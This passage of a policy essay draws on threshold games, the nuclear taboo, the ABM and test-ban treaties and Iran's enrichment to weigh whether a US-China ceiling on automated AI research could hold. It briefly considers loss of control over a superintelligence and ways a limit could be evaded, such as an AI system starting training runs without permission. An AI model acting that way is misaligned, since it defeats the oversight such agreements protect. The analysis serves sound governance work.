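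*Climate Negotiations in the Lab* (2017) tested a more formal kind of communication with an uncertain threshold. Players voted on a full list of what each would contribute, which passed only if everyone agreed. Although the vote wasn't binding, groups often agreed on the best total and mostly kept to it, even when contributing cost some players more than others. Groups that couldn't agree did worse. A detailed plan may succeed where separate pledges fail because each player can see what the others expect of them in return. For an AI ceiling, this favours a joint schedule of what each laboratory may do over separate national promises to be careful.

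Intermediate targets may also help a little. In another 2011 experiment, Milinski and colleagues required groups to reach a smaller total by the middle of the game, which modestly improved their chance of reaching the final total. The threshold was again known. Two governments could likewise agree on a lower limit that they would reach years before the ceiling, which would show each whether the other was willing to stop at all.

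### An unknown danger and a vague rule

The threshold experiments test uncertainty about where danger begins, not vagueness about what a rule forbids. A student in Magdeburg might not know whether 150 chips would be enough, but nobody could dispute how many chips the group had contributed or whether the total had reached the number on the wheel.

Climate policy involves both kinds of uncertainty. Governments chose the 2°C limit as a benchmark, while physics determines the temperature at which an ice sheet collapses. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that talk of tipping points encourages people to confuse the two.

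An AI limit could be clear even if no one knew where the danger began. Suppose the United States and China each agree to use no more than 100,000 advanced chips for AI research. Inspectors could count the chips, but the danger might begin at 60,000 or at a million. Or both governments might be convinced that AI becomes dangerous once it does research without human direction, yet disagree about whether a scientist who approves 200 projects a day is directing it. More research on AI risks would help in the first case, and an agreed definition in the second. With a ban on "superintelligence", it is unclear both where the danger begins and what the ban covers.

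The Magdeburg results suggest that a clear rule doesn't remove the effects of an uncertain threshold. With a threshold between 140 and 160, the group would be safe if every student contributed 16 chips. The rule was obvious, and 64% of the students pledged exactly 16. Although everyone understood the pledge, only 33% contributed that amount. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is very uncertain, fear of crossing it won't be enough, and countries need some means of enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

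A vague rule would probably make matters worse, because a player who gave less could claim to have kept the promise. Such disputes can't arise in an experiment where a computer counts the chips. There is some evidence that people cope badly when they don't know the odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that uncertainty did the most harm when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. This last case is closer to the situation with AI, where nobody can put reliable odds on the level of automation at which control would be lost. But the players were uncertain about the danger, while their obligations remained easy to measure.

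### From students to governments

Most of the players in these experiments were students or other volunteers with little at stake. In the Australian experiment, the average payment was about $20, including $10 for attending. Governments have professional analysts and far more to lose, but they also answer to companies, voters and armed forces that may benefit from continued AI development. Unlike the players, the United States and China would also have to keep dealing with each other after a failure.

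The games also leave out secrecy. The computer recorded every contribution correctly, and in the repeated games it showed the contributions to the whole group after each round. A government, in contrast, could announce that it had stopped automating research and continue in a laboratory that its rival didn't know about. Ten rounds in a single session also leave little time for either side to build trust or exploit it.

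In the threshold games, only the total counts, so one player's generosity can make up for another's meanness. If a single laboratory could lose control of a superintelligence, though, American restraint wouldn't make up for a Chinese laboratory's recklessness, or the reverse. Free riding would then be less tempting, because a country that went too far couldn't rely on its rival's caution to save it. The games are a better guide to dangers that grow with both countries' combined actions, such as competitive pressure to cut back on safety testing.

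None of these experiments reproduces salami tactics, because the players had no rival testing their resolve and couldn't threaten an attack. A closer test would be to pay one player to advance toward a limit described only in words, and let the other decide after each step whether the first had crossed it and whether to pay for a response.

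## The history of the divide between conventional and nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although the nuclear powers never signed a treaty banning all use and some of them lost wars to opponents without nuclear weapons. The volunteers in the laboratory games played for small sums, but these governments had a great deal to lose and still kept to a limit they had never negotiated. The firebreak is therefore the best historical evidence that rivals can keep to an unwritten limit. How strongly it suggests that an AI ceiling would hold depends on why the firebreak did.

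### Why "none" is easier to agree on than "some"

Germany and the Western Allies both had poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used it in battle. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called the non-use of gas a largely tacit agreement, one reached mostly without negotiating. He listed other rules the two sides might have followed, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these might have favoured neither side. But enemies who could barely communicate would have had to guess the same rule, and any rule that allowed some gas would have led to further questions about how much, where and when, which "no gas" avoided.

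Schelling concluded that tacit limits have to differ from the alternatives in kind, because a difference of degree gives nobody a reason to stop at one point and not the next. An army that retreats to a river can expect its enemy to believe it will make a stand there. If it stops in the middle of a plain, the enemy has no reason to think it won't retreat further. Similarly, the US sent the French army in Indochina equipment but no troops. It could show that it was sending no soldiers at all, but it would have struggled to convince anyone that it would send only a few.

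By 1960, engineers could make nuclear weapons in a wide range of sizes, so governments could have drawn a line at any size. Schelling thought no particular size stood out for that reason. He imagined a group of people who each write down a limit on nuclear weapons and win a prize if they all write the same one. Their rules could cover size, targets or warning, or ban the weapons altogether. He predicted that people would be more likely to match on simple all-or-none rules than on complicated ones. He offered this as an illustration and didn't claim it proved which limits would last in a war.

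An all-or-none line also makes a small violation more alarming. If Western troops had crossed a few miles into the Soviet Union, Soviet leaders would have had a strong reason to respond at once, because there was no other obvious place to stop the advance. Salami tactics are difficult against such a line, because a government that wants to cross the firebreak in small steps still has to begin with a nuclear explosion.

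### Leaders who tried to remove the line

During the Korean War, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to urge President Harry Truman not to use nuclear weapons. Truman didn't use them, although his forces came close to defeat in 1950 and later fought Chinese armies to a stalemate. He doesn't seem to have been trying to start a tradition of not using them. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) could not recall the US government of the time worrying much about showing the world that the weapons were usable.

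President Dwight Eisenhower's administration wanted more freedom to use nuclear weapons. In February 1953 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the United States should "break down this false distinction" between them and other weapons. In October Dulles said that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". A few weeks later, Eisenhower approved a policy document that described nuclear weapons as being "as available for use as other munitions". In March 1955, when China was threatening the Taiwanese-held island of Quemoy, he said he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

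Schelling takes these statements as attempts to change people's attitudes and doubts that they reflected settled policy. Dulles probably wouldn't have complained about the taboo if it had affected no one. Schelling adds that an unwritten convention can be harder to destroy than a written one, because it exists in people's minds. Dulles couldn't end other people's revulsion by giving notice, as a government can when it withdraws from a treaty.

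An official who wanted to erode the divide could look for a use of nuclear weapons that few people would object to. In 1954, US officials discussed dropping three small atomic bombs to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser whose history of nuclear decisions Schelling cites, believed that Dulles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also hoped to make atomic bombs internationally acceptable. If China had invaded Quemoy, the United States could have fired short-range nuclear weapons at troops on ships or empty beaches, and Schelling thinks European allies might have approved.

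This was close to salami tactics, because Dulles would have begun with the least objectionable use and relied on it as a precedent. China never launched the invasion, so the line may have survived the 1950s partly by luck.

### How non-use became a tradition

The next two presidents took the opposite approach. In 1962, John F. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, began a campaign to build up conventional forces in Europe so that NATO would depend less on nuclear weapons. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". He said that no nation had used a nuclear weapon against another for "19 peril-filled years", and that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling points out that Johnson treated those years as an investment, which a president would lose by using even a small nuclear weapon.

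The Soviet Union prepared to observe the same limit while denying that it existed. Throughout the 1960s, its officials insisted that a war in Europe would inevitably be nuclear. Yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could carry conventional bombs, which would have been useless in such a war. It later fought a long and humiliating war in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons.

Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union. It is a weaker explanation for restraint in Vietnam or Afghanistan, where the opponents had no nuclear weapons, although North Vietnam's allies did. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of the restraint to a "nuclear taboo", a shared belief that using the weapons is wrong. In her account, Eisenhower held back in Korea because he worried about public reactions at home and abroad, even though many of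 his officials thought nuclear weapons could stop the Chinese advance. Other scholars describe a tradition that leaders keep to protect their reputation or avoid setting a precedent. Leaders may break such a tradition if the benefit is large enough, whereas a taboo should hold even then.

Even Schelling was prepared to cross the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he wrote a memo for Kennedy on how to use nuclear weapons if the Soviets moved against West Berlin. He advised using them to frighten Soviet leaders into backing down, with little regard for what they destroyed. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, notes that this could have meant a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans would then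 use twelve, until somebody decided to launch an all-out first strike. Schelling's own theory supports Nitze's objection, because it implies that there is no obvious place to stop once any nuclear weapon has been used.

Schelling returned to the subject in *Arms and Influence*, where he considered low-yield nuclear strikes to coerce China. In a passage Gavin quotes, he weighed the issues at stake in such an attack against "the rupturing of our antinuclear traditions". He valued the tradition but could imagine a war important enough to justify breaking it.

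### Small bombs and nuclear dynamite

By the end of Eisenhower's presidency, the smallest nuclear weapons could be less powerful than the largest conventional ones. Some military planners thought these small nuclear weapons should not carry the stigma of Hiroshima. Their opponents replied that soldiers would be most tempted to use the least destructive nuclear weapons, and that any first use, however small, would open the way to larger uses.

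The neutron bomb provoked this argument twice, in the early 1960s and again under President Jimmy Carter in the late 1970s. It was a small nuclear weapon whose radiation could kill people at distances where its blast and heat did comparatively little damage. Because it would probably have destroyed less than other nuclear weapons, critics feared that commanders would use it where they would never consider a larger bomb. After a hostile public reaction, Carter's administration didn't deploy it.

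Peaceful nuclear explosions also threatened the distinction between conventional and nuclear weapons. Engineers hoped to use them to dig harbours, new river beds in northern Russia and a canal to carry the waters of the Nile. According to Schelling, the decisive objection was that they would get the world used to nuclear explosions. In 1960, he had suggested that a government wanting more freedom to use nuclear weapons could weaken the distinction by using "nuclear dynamite" for earth-moving in poor countries. In the 1970s, he saw American arms-control and energy specialists unanimously dismiss a proposal to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns, without thinking their objections needed explaining.

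Those who defended the firebreak therefore preserved it by rejecting some nuclear uses that might have done good. Defending an AI ceiling in the same way would require much greater sacrifices. Governments that wanted to keep AI out of research altogether would have to give up harmless tools that save laboratories time every day, whereas few people ever depended on nuclear bombs to dig harbours.

### What the public says it would approve

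Survey experiments cast doubt on how deeply people object to nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to consider an attack on a terrorist base in Syria. According to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*, every participant read that a nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success, while the chance for a conventional strike was 90%, 70% or 45%, depending on the group. People preferred conventional weapons when the odds were equal, but support for the nuclear strike rose dramatically when it was more likely to succeed. Those who still opposed it seemed mainly worried that other countries would follow the precedent. Press and colleagues concluded that the public's aversion to nuclear use is weak and hardly resembles a taboo.

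Sagan and Valentino later asked Americans about a hypothetical choice modelled on Truman's in 1945. The United States could continue a ground war in Iran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 67% preferred the bombing when it was conventional and 55.6% when it was nuclear. The number of deaths was the same, so the difference of about 11 percentage points is a rough measure of how much people cared that the weapon was nuclear.

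In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers in the same scenario for 2,957 American adults. This time the nuclear strike would reduce American losses to zero.

| American soldiers expected to die in the ground war | Support for a nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians | Support for a nuclear strike killing 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
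| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Even when only 100 soldiers were expected to die, more than a fifth of participants chose the nuclear strike. Slovic and colleagues then offered everyone both strikes as alternatives to the ground war. People who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million became more willing to use a nuclear weapon once a less deadly one was available, which supports the old worry about the neutron bomb. Among people who had first seen only the smaller strike, total support for nuclear use rose only from 31.6% to 32.2% after they saw the larger one.

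Some people outside the United States also say they would accept nuclear use. Experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, found support for it of between 37% and 54%, even when a foreign country carried out the strike. However, none of the targets had nuclear weapons, so the results are weak evidence of what people would accept in a war between the United States and China.

Surveys that ask about the rule itself produce very different answers. A UMass Amherst laboratory found that 83% of Americans think it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a civilian area. Many people evidently support the rule until someone describes a situation in which breaking it would save American soldiers. *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* describes the same laboratory's June 2025 survey of 750 US veterans and serving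 troops. Asked to imagine being ordered to help bomb a city with nuclear weapons, 44% said they would comply and 42% said they would refuse.

Charli Carpenter, who directs the laboratory, thinks the taboo may be growing stronger. She and her colleague Montgomery reran Sagan and Valentino's Iran experiment with added questions about law and ethics, and found that rules against attacking civilians did significantly restrain people's answers. The wording of a survey therefore affects how strong the taboo appears.

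In the experiments with the highest support, participants were told what a strike would achieve and didn't have to worry about retaliation. Presidents have had no such assurances, and since 1945 they have always decided against using nuclear weapons. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), a blog post about an early version of the 2013 study, observed that almost nobody in either party in Washington had talked seriously about using nuclear weapons in a preventive war against Iran. The firebreak probably depends more on leaders' caution than on public horror. Supporters of an AI ceiling therefore shouldn't count on public opinion to enforce it, especially if people come to believe that crossing it would cure diseases or save soldiers' lives.

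### Five differences between the firebreak and an AI ceiling

A war becomes nuclear at a distinct moment, when the first nuclear weapon explodes. Full automation of AI research has no such moment if a laboratory replaces people one task at a time. Superintelligence might also arrive gradually, as a system overtakes people in one field after another.

A nuclear attack would also be visible to almost everyone. Other governments would detect it, and journalists would report it within hours. But a data centre looks the same from outside whether people or AI agents choose the experiments. A foreign government would need spies or inspectors to find out which, and its public would have to trust its account.

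The firebreak has meant the same thing to American and Soviet leaders. Despite their other disagreements, they didn't argue about whether a particular bomb was nuclear, because that was a matter of physics. There is no comparable test for whether a scientist who approves 200 projects a day is still directing the research.

The firebreak applies to nuclear weapons of every size. Schelling wrote that the only limit on atomic weapons so obvious that it "goes without saying" was "no size, on any target". Both proposed AI ceilings are matters of degree, because they depend on how much of the research people still do or how far a system surpasses them. The AI equivalent of "no gas" would be a ban on using AI in AI research at all, but laboratories crossed that line when they began letting AI write code. They can now only negotiate over how much AI to allow, which Schelling considered much harder.

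More than 80 years without nuclear use also support the firebreak between conventional and nuclear weapons, and in some wars during that time a nuclear power accepted defeat. No country has yet reached an agreed AI ceiling and stopped there, so neither the United States nor China has seen the other resist the temptation to go past one.

A rule can work even if it makes little practical sense. During the Korean War, the United States didn't bomb air bases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. Schelling says that Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria kept to this rule by touching their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. Requiring a human signature on every AI project might serve the same purpose, because both governments would recognise it and an unsigned project would be an obvious violation. But the rule in Korea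 only had to keep the war from spreading, so it was enough that both sides respected it. An AI ceiling also has to keep laboratories from building a system that nobody can control, and a signature won't prevent that if the scientist signs plans without reading them.

### Limiting use and limiting development

The firebreak forbids countries from using nuclear weapons but leaves them free to build more. The United States and the Soviet Union accumulated tens of thousands without crossing it. An AI ceiling would forbid developing a capability, which makes it more like a test ban or a missile treaty.

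Countries can keep a limit on using nuclear weapons without giving up much, because they still have the weapons and can respond within hours if a rival uses one. But a government that stops short of automated AI research has no finished system in reserve. If a rival secretly continues, the government has to catch up and may not get the chance.

Each war that ends without a nuclear explosion gives the next leader another reason to hold back, whereas the step across an AI ceiling gets smaller and cheaper each year as permitted work improves chips and methods.

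The 2024 statement by the United States and China on human control of nuclear weapons is closer to the firebreak, since it limits a use of AI and not its development. But a violation would be much harder to see, because nobody outside a command centre could tell whether a person or a machine had decided to use the weapons.

### Whether governments could build such a line for AI

Supporters of an AI ceiling can reply that the firebreak had no tradition behind it in 1950 either. In 1960, Schelling wrote that atomic weapons were different because of "a powerful tradition that they are different", and that governments could strengthen or erode that tradition by how they talked and acted. Dulles tried to erode it and failed, while his successors strengthened it and the Soviet Union went along. The Soviet example is encouraging for relations with China, since Schelling recalls that few people in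 the 1950s or 1960s would have expected Soviet leaders to behave in Afghanistan as if nuclear weapons didn't exist.

McNamara's conventional forces in Europe were better evidence of intent than a speech because they cost a lot of money. They suggest what a government would have to do to show that it intends to respect an AI capability ceiling. It could require its laboratories to employ people for research decisions that AI could make faster, and let foreign observers watch. Its response to the first open violation would also matter. Schelling advised that if the United States ever used nuclear weapons to defend Quemoy, it should worry less about the island than about the precedents it was setting for later wars.

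But the leaders who built the tradition against using nuclear weapons could draw on an existing physical difference between nuclear and conventional weapons, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown the world what nuclear weapons do. AI has had no comparable event. If the first were a loss of control over a superintelligence, it would come too late for anyone to learn restraint from it.

Repeated restraint also builds trust only if the other side can see it. If the United States and China agreed to let AI do no more than 90% of their research, and both kept to it for ten years, each might still suspect the other of having reached 95%. They would have a better chance of building trust with a rule that allows no exceptions, such as a ban on any AI system starting to train a new model without a named person's permission. Inspectors could look for a single unauthorised training run, although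 the permission could still be meaningless if the official giving it were careless.

Schelling didn't know whether the nuclear tradition would have survived an early breach. If Truman had used the bomb in Korea, people might have been so horrified that no one ever used it again, or they might have come to see it as an effective weapon like any other. Johnson could look back on 19 years without a breach, but a limit on AI might have much less time to become a tradition, since in Gan's scenario AI overtakes human scientists within 18 months.

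## Arms-control limits whose meaning was disputed or that were approached by degrees

Agreements on building and testing weapons resemble an AI ceiling more closely than the firebreak does, and each has a written text to compare with what governments later did. Four of them ran into different problems: disputed wording, unreliable measurement, an undefined term, and exact numerical limits that were openly exceeded.

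### The ABM Treaty and technology nobody had built

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) explains that a country might build more missiles to overwhelm a rival's defences. Some of the treaty's limits were easy to count. Each country could have 100 launchers at each of two sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Other limits relied on descriptions, such as Article V's ban on developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

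The negotiators knew that lasers might one day shoot down missiles, so they added Agreed Statement D, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Under it, the two countries would discuss specific limits on systems "based on other physical principles" if these were "created in the future". The statement did not address whether either country could develop and test such systems in the meantime.

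This omission became important after President Ronald Reagan announced a missile-defence research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, in March 1983. Its planners were interested in lasers and particle beams, including space-based ones. On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that the treaty permitted the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts", as Harbour recounts in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*. Until then, US officials had told Congress and their allies that Article V covered the new technologies too.

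McFarlane's "broad" reading had some support in the text. Article II describes ABM systems in terms of 1972 technology, which helped convince government lawyers that the treaty's bans did not cover later inventions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* (1986). The lawyers also concluded that the United States had proposed a ban on exotic weapons during the negotiations and the Soviets had refused it. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), from the CIA's archive, adds that Statement D would have been unnecessary if Article II already covered future technology.

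Supporters of the "narrow" reading thought that Article V banned all space-based and mobile systems, whatever the technology, and that Statement D covered only new kinds of fixed, land-based system. On this reading, a country could develop and test those systems but could not deploy them without further agreement.

Paul Nitze, a special adviser on arms control who had helped negotiate the treaty, wrote to McFarlane the day after the broadcast. In his *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, he called the legal question "ambiguous" but doubted that the United States needed the new reading. The traditional one already allowed the entire planned five-year, $26 billion research programme.

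He also saw a danger in reading single sentences in isolation. In 1983 the United States had discovered a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, about 800 kilometres from the nearest border. The treaty required early-warning radars to be on a country's edge and face outward. Agreed Statement F set a numerical limit on the power of other large radars but exempted those tracking objects in space, and the Soviets relied on that exemption. The Americans could answer only by appealing to the purpose of the whole treaty, the kind of argument McFarlane had just rejected for lasers.

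On 11 October Reagan decided that the broad reading was fully justified but that the programme would keep to the narrow one as a matter of policy. Two years later Congress restricted spending to tests that fitted the narrow reading. An internal memo in the State Department's Office of the Historian collection records a suggestion to go further and adopt an interpretation "broader than the broad interpretation".

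### What is a component?

In early 1987 Nitze discussed the treaty with John Rhinelander, who had been the American delegation's legal adviser in 1972. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Rhinelander said the real issue was "what is a component", and the two agreed that the broad and narrow readings were not the central problem. The treaty restricted components, but nobody had decided when an experimental laser or a sensor on an aircraft became capable enough to count as one.

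Nitze had discussed a remedy with the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov. The two governments would list the new technologies and set a threshold for each, as the treaty already did for radars. Testing would be unrestricted below the threshold, and for anything above it the governments would agree on what counted as testing a missile defence. They never adopted such a list.

The two Americans also remembered the original negotiations differently. Rhinelander recalled that both sides had agreed that Article V covered current and new technologies. Nitze replied that the Soviet negotiator had spoken only of "future systems", which could have meant future versions of the old technology. "No one thought of mirrors in space then," Nitze said. Two members of the same delegation disagreed about this after 15 years, so American and Chinese officials could also sincerely disagree about what they had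 meant by "fully autonomous" AI research, particularly once laboratories were using methods unknown at the time of signing.

The Krasnoyarsk dispute ended in 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty and repeated a promise to dismantle it. The dispute over lasers ended in 1993, when Bill Clinton's new administration returned to the narrow reading and said that Article V applied "without regard to technology utilized", according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. That settled the question in Washington, but a later president could have reopened it.

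### Where a short-range defence becomes a long-range one

The ABM Treaty did not limit defences against shorter-range missiles, known as theatre defences, but it forbade either country to give them the ability to stop long-range missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* notes that the text drew no precise line between the two. This mattered more after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq fired dozens of Scud missiles and American Patriot batteries had limited success against them. The United States wanted better theatre defences, and every improvement would bring them closer to what the treaty banned. This was a form of creep, because the aim was to protect troops from missiles like the Scud.

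The two governments spent the next four years negotiating over speeds, each proposing numbers that suited its own interests. In November 1993 the United States proposed to count an interceptor as a theatre weapon if it had only been shown to hit targets travelling at 5 kilometres per second or less. Russia wanted to limit the interceptors themselves to 3 kilometres per second, which would have allowed the US Army's new system but ruled out faster ones that the Navy and Air Force were planning. In July 1994 the Americans suggested limits of 3 kilometres per second for interceptors on land, 4.5 at sea and 5.5 in the air.

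The agreements they signed in September 1997 were clearest about slower interceptors, which worried Russia least. Interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres per second complied with the treaty if neither country tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The same test limits applied to faster interceptors, and neither country could base them in space. But the faster systems were the hardest cases, and deciding whether one complied remained the "national responsibility" of the country that owned it, according to a fact sheet from the Federation of American Scientists.

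The speed limit also applied to how fast an interceptor had flown in tests, which was easier to observe than how fast it could fly. A country could have stayed within the limit by never testing a fast interceptor at full speed. Similarly, a developer could stay within an AI limit based on test results by avoiding the test.

The 1997 agreements never took effect. After decades of argument over its wording, the ABM Treaty ended when the United States used its exit clause. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States withdrew the following June. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a similar clause for an AI agreement and suggests four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond if an outside country began to catch up.

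### The Threshold Test Ban and the size of an explosion

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither ratified it for 16 years, though both said they would observe the limit from 1976. Nobody disputed what 150 kilotons meant, but compliance was hard to check because each government had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from thousands of kilometres away.

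Seismologists made these estimates from the strength of the shaking at distant stations. Magnitude rises with the logarithm of an explosion's yield, roughly as

m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a depends on the rock at and beneath the test site. The Americans knew a for Nevada because they knew the yields of their own tests there. But the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion in Kazakhstan produced a higher magnitude than one of the same size in Nevada.

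If the difference is 0.3 of a magnitude unit, an analyst who used the Nevada value would overestimate the yield of every Soviet test by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal explosion of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 375. The US government corrected for the difference, but many seismologists thought its correction was too small. Individual estimates also varied. With an uncertainty factor of two, a single 150-kiloton test could appear to be anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons.

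The two governments had foreseen part of this problem. In 1974 they agreed that designers could not predict yields exactly and that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. The allowance did not settle how to measure a test's actual yield.

In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet nuclear tests were a "likely violation" of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, while admitting that the evidence was ambiguous. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that the Soviet tests were consistent with the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. The accusation probably rested on a mistake about the geology of the test site. If the United States had been committed to responding to violations with sabotage, it might have attacked a country that was complying with the treaty.

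The two countries settled the matter by measuring explosions together. In August 1988 Soviet scientists brought their instruments to a test in Nevada, and in September American scientists did the same in Kazakhstan. The Americans used a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from one end, and they calculated the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortened. Scientists could then compare this figure with the seismic readings for the same test and work out the correct value of a.

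A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to take such measurements at the other's larger tests. The treaty came into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test. The two sides had taken 16 years to agree on how to measure tests against a single numerical limit.

### The test ban that does not define a nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 replaces the threshold with a complete ban, which seems to avoid both problems, but it does not define a nuclear explosion. Its members promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The ban has no number to argue over and, like the firebreak, depends on an all-or-none rule.

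Weapon designers can run experiments that release almost no nuclear energy. In a subcritical experiment, they use conventional explosives to compress plutonium, but too little of it to sustain a chain reaction. In a slightly larger experiment, the reaction sustains itself for an instant and may release as much energy as a few pounds of TNT. During the test-ban negotiations, the nuclear powers at first wanted to exempt some very small explosions but disagreed about how small. In August 1995, France and the United States gave up on an exemption and supported "zero yield", which would allow subcritical experiments but ban anything larger. Britain, Russia and China later accepted a ban without an exemption.

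American negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty deliberately left "nuclear explosion" undefined because they feared that a technical definition would create loopholes. They relied instead on the negotiating record and other governments' public statements. Opponents in the US Senate, which rejected the treaty in 1999, doubted that Russia and China understood the ban as the United States did.

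Those doubts have returned several times. In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to the zero-yield standard. When asked whether Russia had carried out tests that broke the standard, he said only that it had the capability. Two weeks later his agency made a firmer accusation, which Russia denied.

In October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would be "noncritical explosions", which the treaty allows. In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told a conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had tried to hide such tests from seismic monitors. China denied this. The organisation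 that runs the treaty's monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. The network reliably detects explosions of about 500 tons or more, so the finding could not rule out a much smaller one.

The treaty is not in force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Even so, the ban has worked well against large explosions. Only North Korea has openly tested a weapon this century, and other countries detected all six of its tests. The disputes are about the smallest experiments, where an illegal one and a legal one may take place in similar underground chambers and look the same from outside.

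Even a total ban on AI systems starting to train new models without permission could be unclear in a similar way if the two sides don't agree on what counts as a new model. Developers constantly make small adjustments to existing models. The United States and China might agree that a six-month training run produces a new model but disagree about an adjustment that takes an afternoon.

### Iran's steps past exact numbers

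The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers left little doubt about what it limited. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3% to 5% for most power stations and about 90% for weapons. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years and to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms in gas form. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measured both.

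The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. A year later, Iran announced that it would begin to exceed the limits in stages and gave the remaining members 60 days to provide economic relief before each new stage. The European governments wanted Iran to return to full compliance, while Iran claimed that the deal allowed it to reduce its commitments because the other side had broken theirs. Because the limits were exact numbers, nobody disputed that Iran had exceeded them, but the parties still disagreed about whether it was entitled to do so.

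The percentages are also a misleading guide to how much enrichment work remains, because most of the work goes into the early stages, when almost all the unwanted uranium-238 is still there. The figures in the third column of the table come from the standard formula for enrichment work, assuming that the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

| Date | Enrichment level | Share of the work needed for 90% already done | Reaction |
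|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 limit | 3.67% | 64% | Iran complied while the United States remained in the deal |
| July 2019 | About 4.5% | 69% | European protests, then a formal dispute procedure in January 2020 |
| January 2021 | 20% | 90% | European condemnation; talks on restoring the deal began in April |
| April 2021 | 60% | 98% | Further condemnation, but the talks continued |
| June 2025 | 60%, with about 440 kg in stock | 98% | Israeli and American military strikes |

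Enriching uranium from 4.5% to 20% completed more than twice as much of the remaining work toward weapons grade as going from 20% to 60%, even though it was a smaller increase in percentage points. A ceiling on AI could be misleading in the same way if governments measured progress on a scale that did not match how much work remained.

Iran moved to 60% enrichment days after an explosion at its Natanz plant, which it blamed on Israeli sabotage. Iran's president described the higher level as a response to the explosion. Iran might have taken the step anyway, since its parliament had already passed a law to expand enrichment. But the timing is a warning for proposals to enforce AI limits by sabotage, because an attack intended as a signal to stop can give the target a reason to speed up.

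Even exact numbers left some room for excuses. In early 2023 inspectors at the Fordow plant found particles of uranium enriched to 83.7%. Iran called them an unintended fluctuation, and the IAEA later said the available information was not inconsistent with this explanation. A brief fluctuation is technically plausible, but a government testing how others would react could have given the same explanation.

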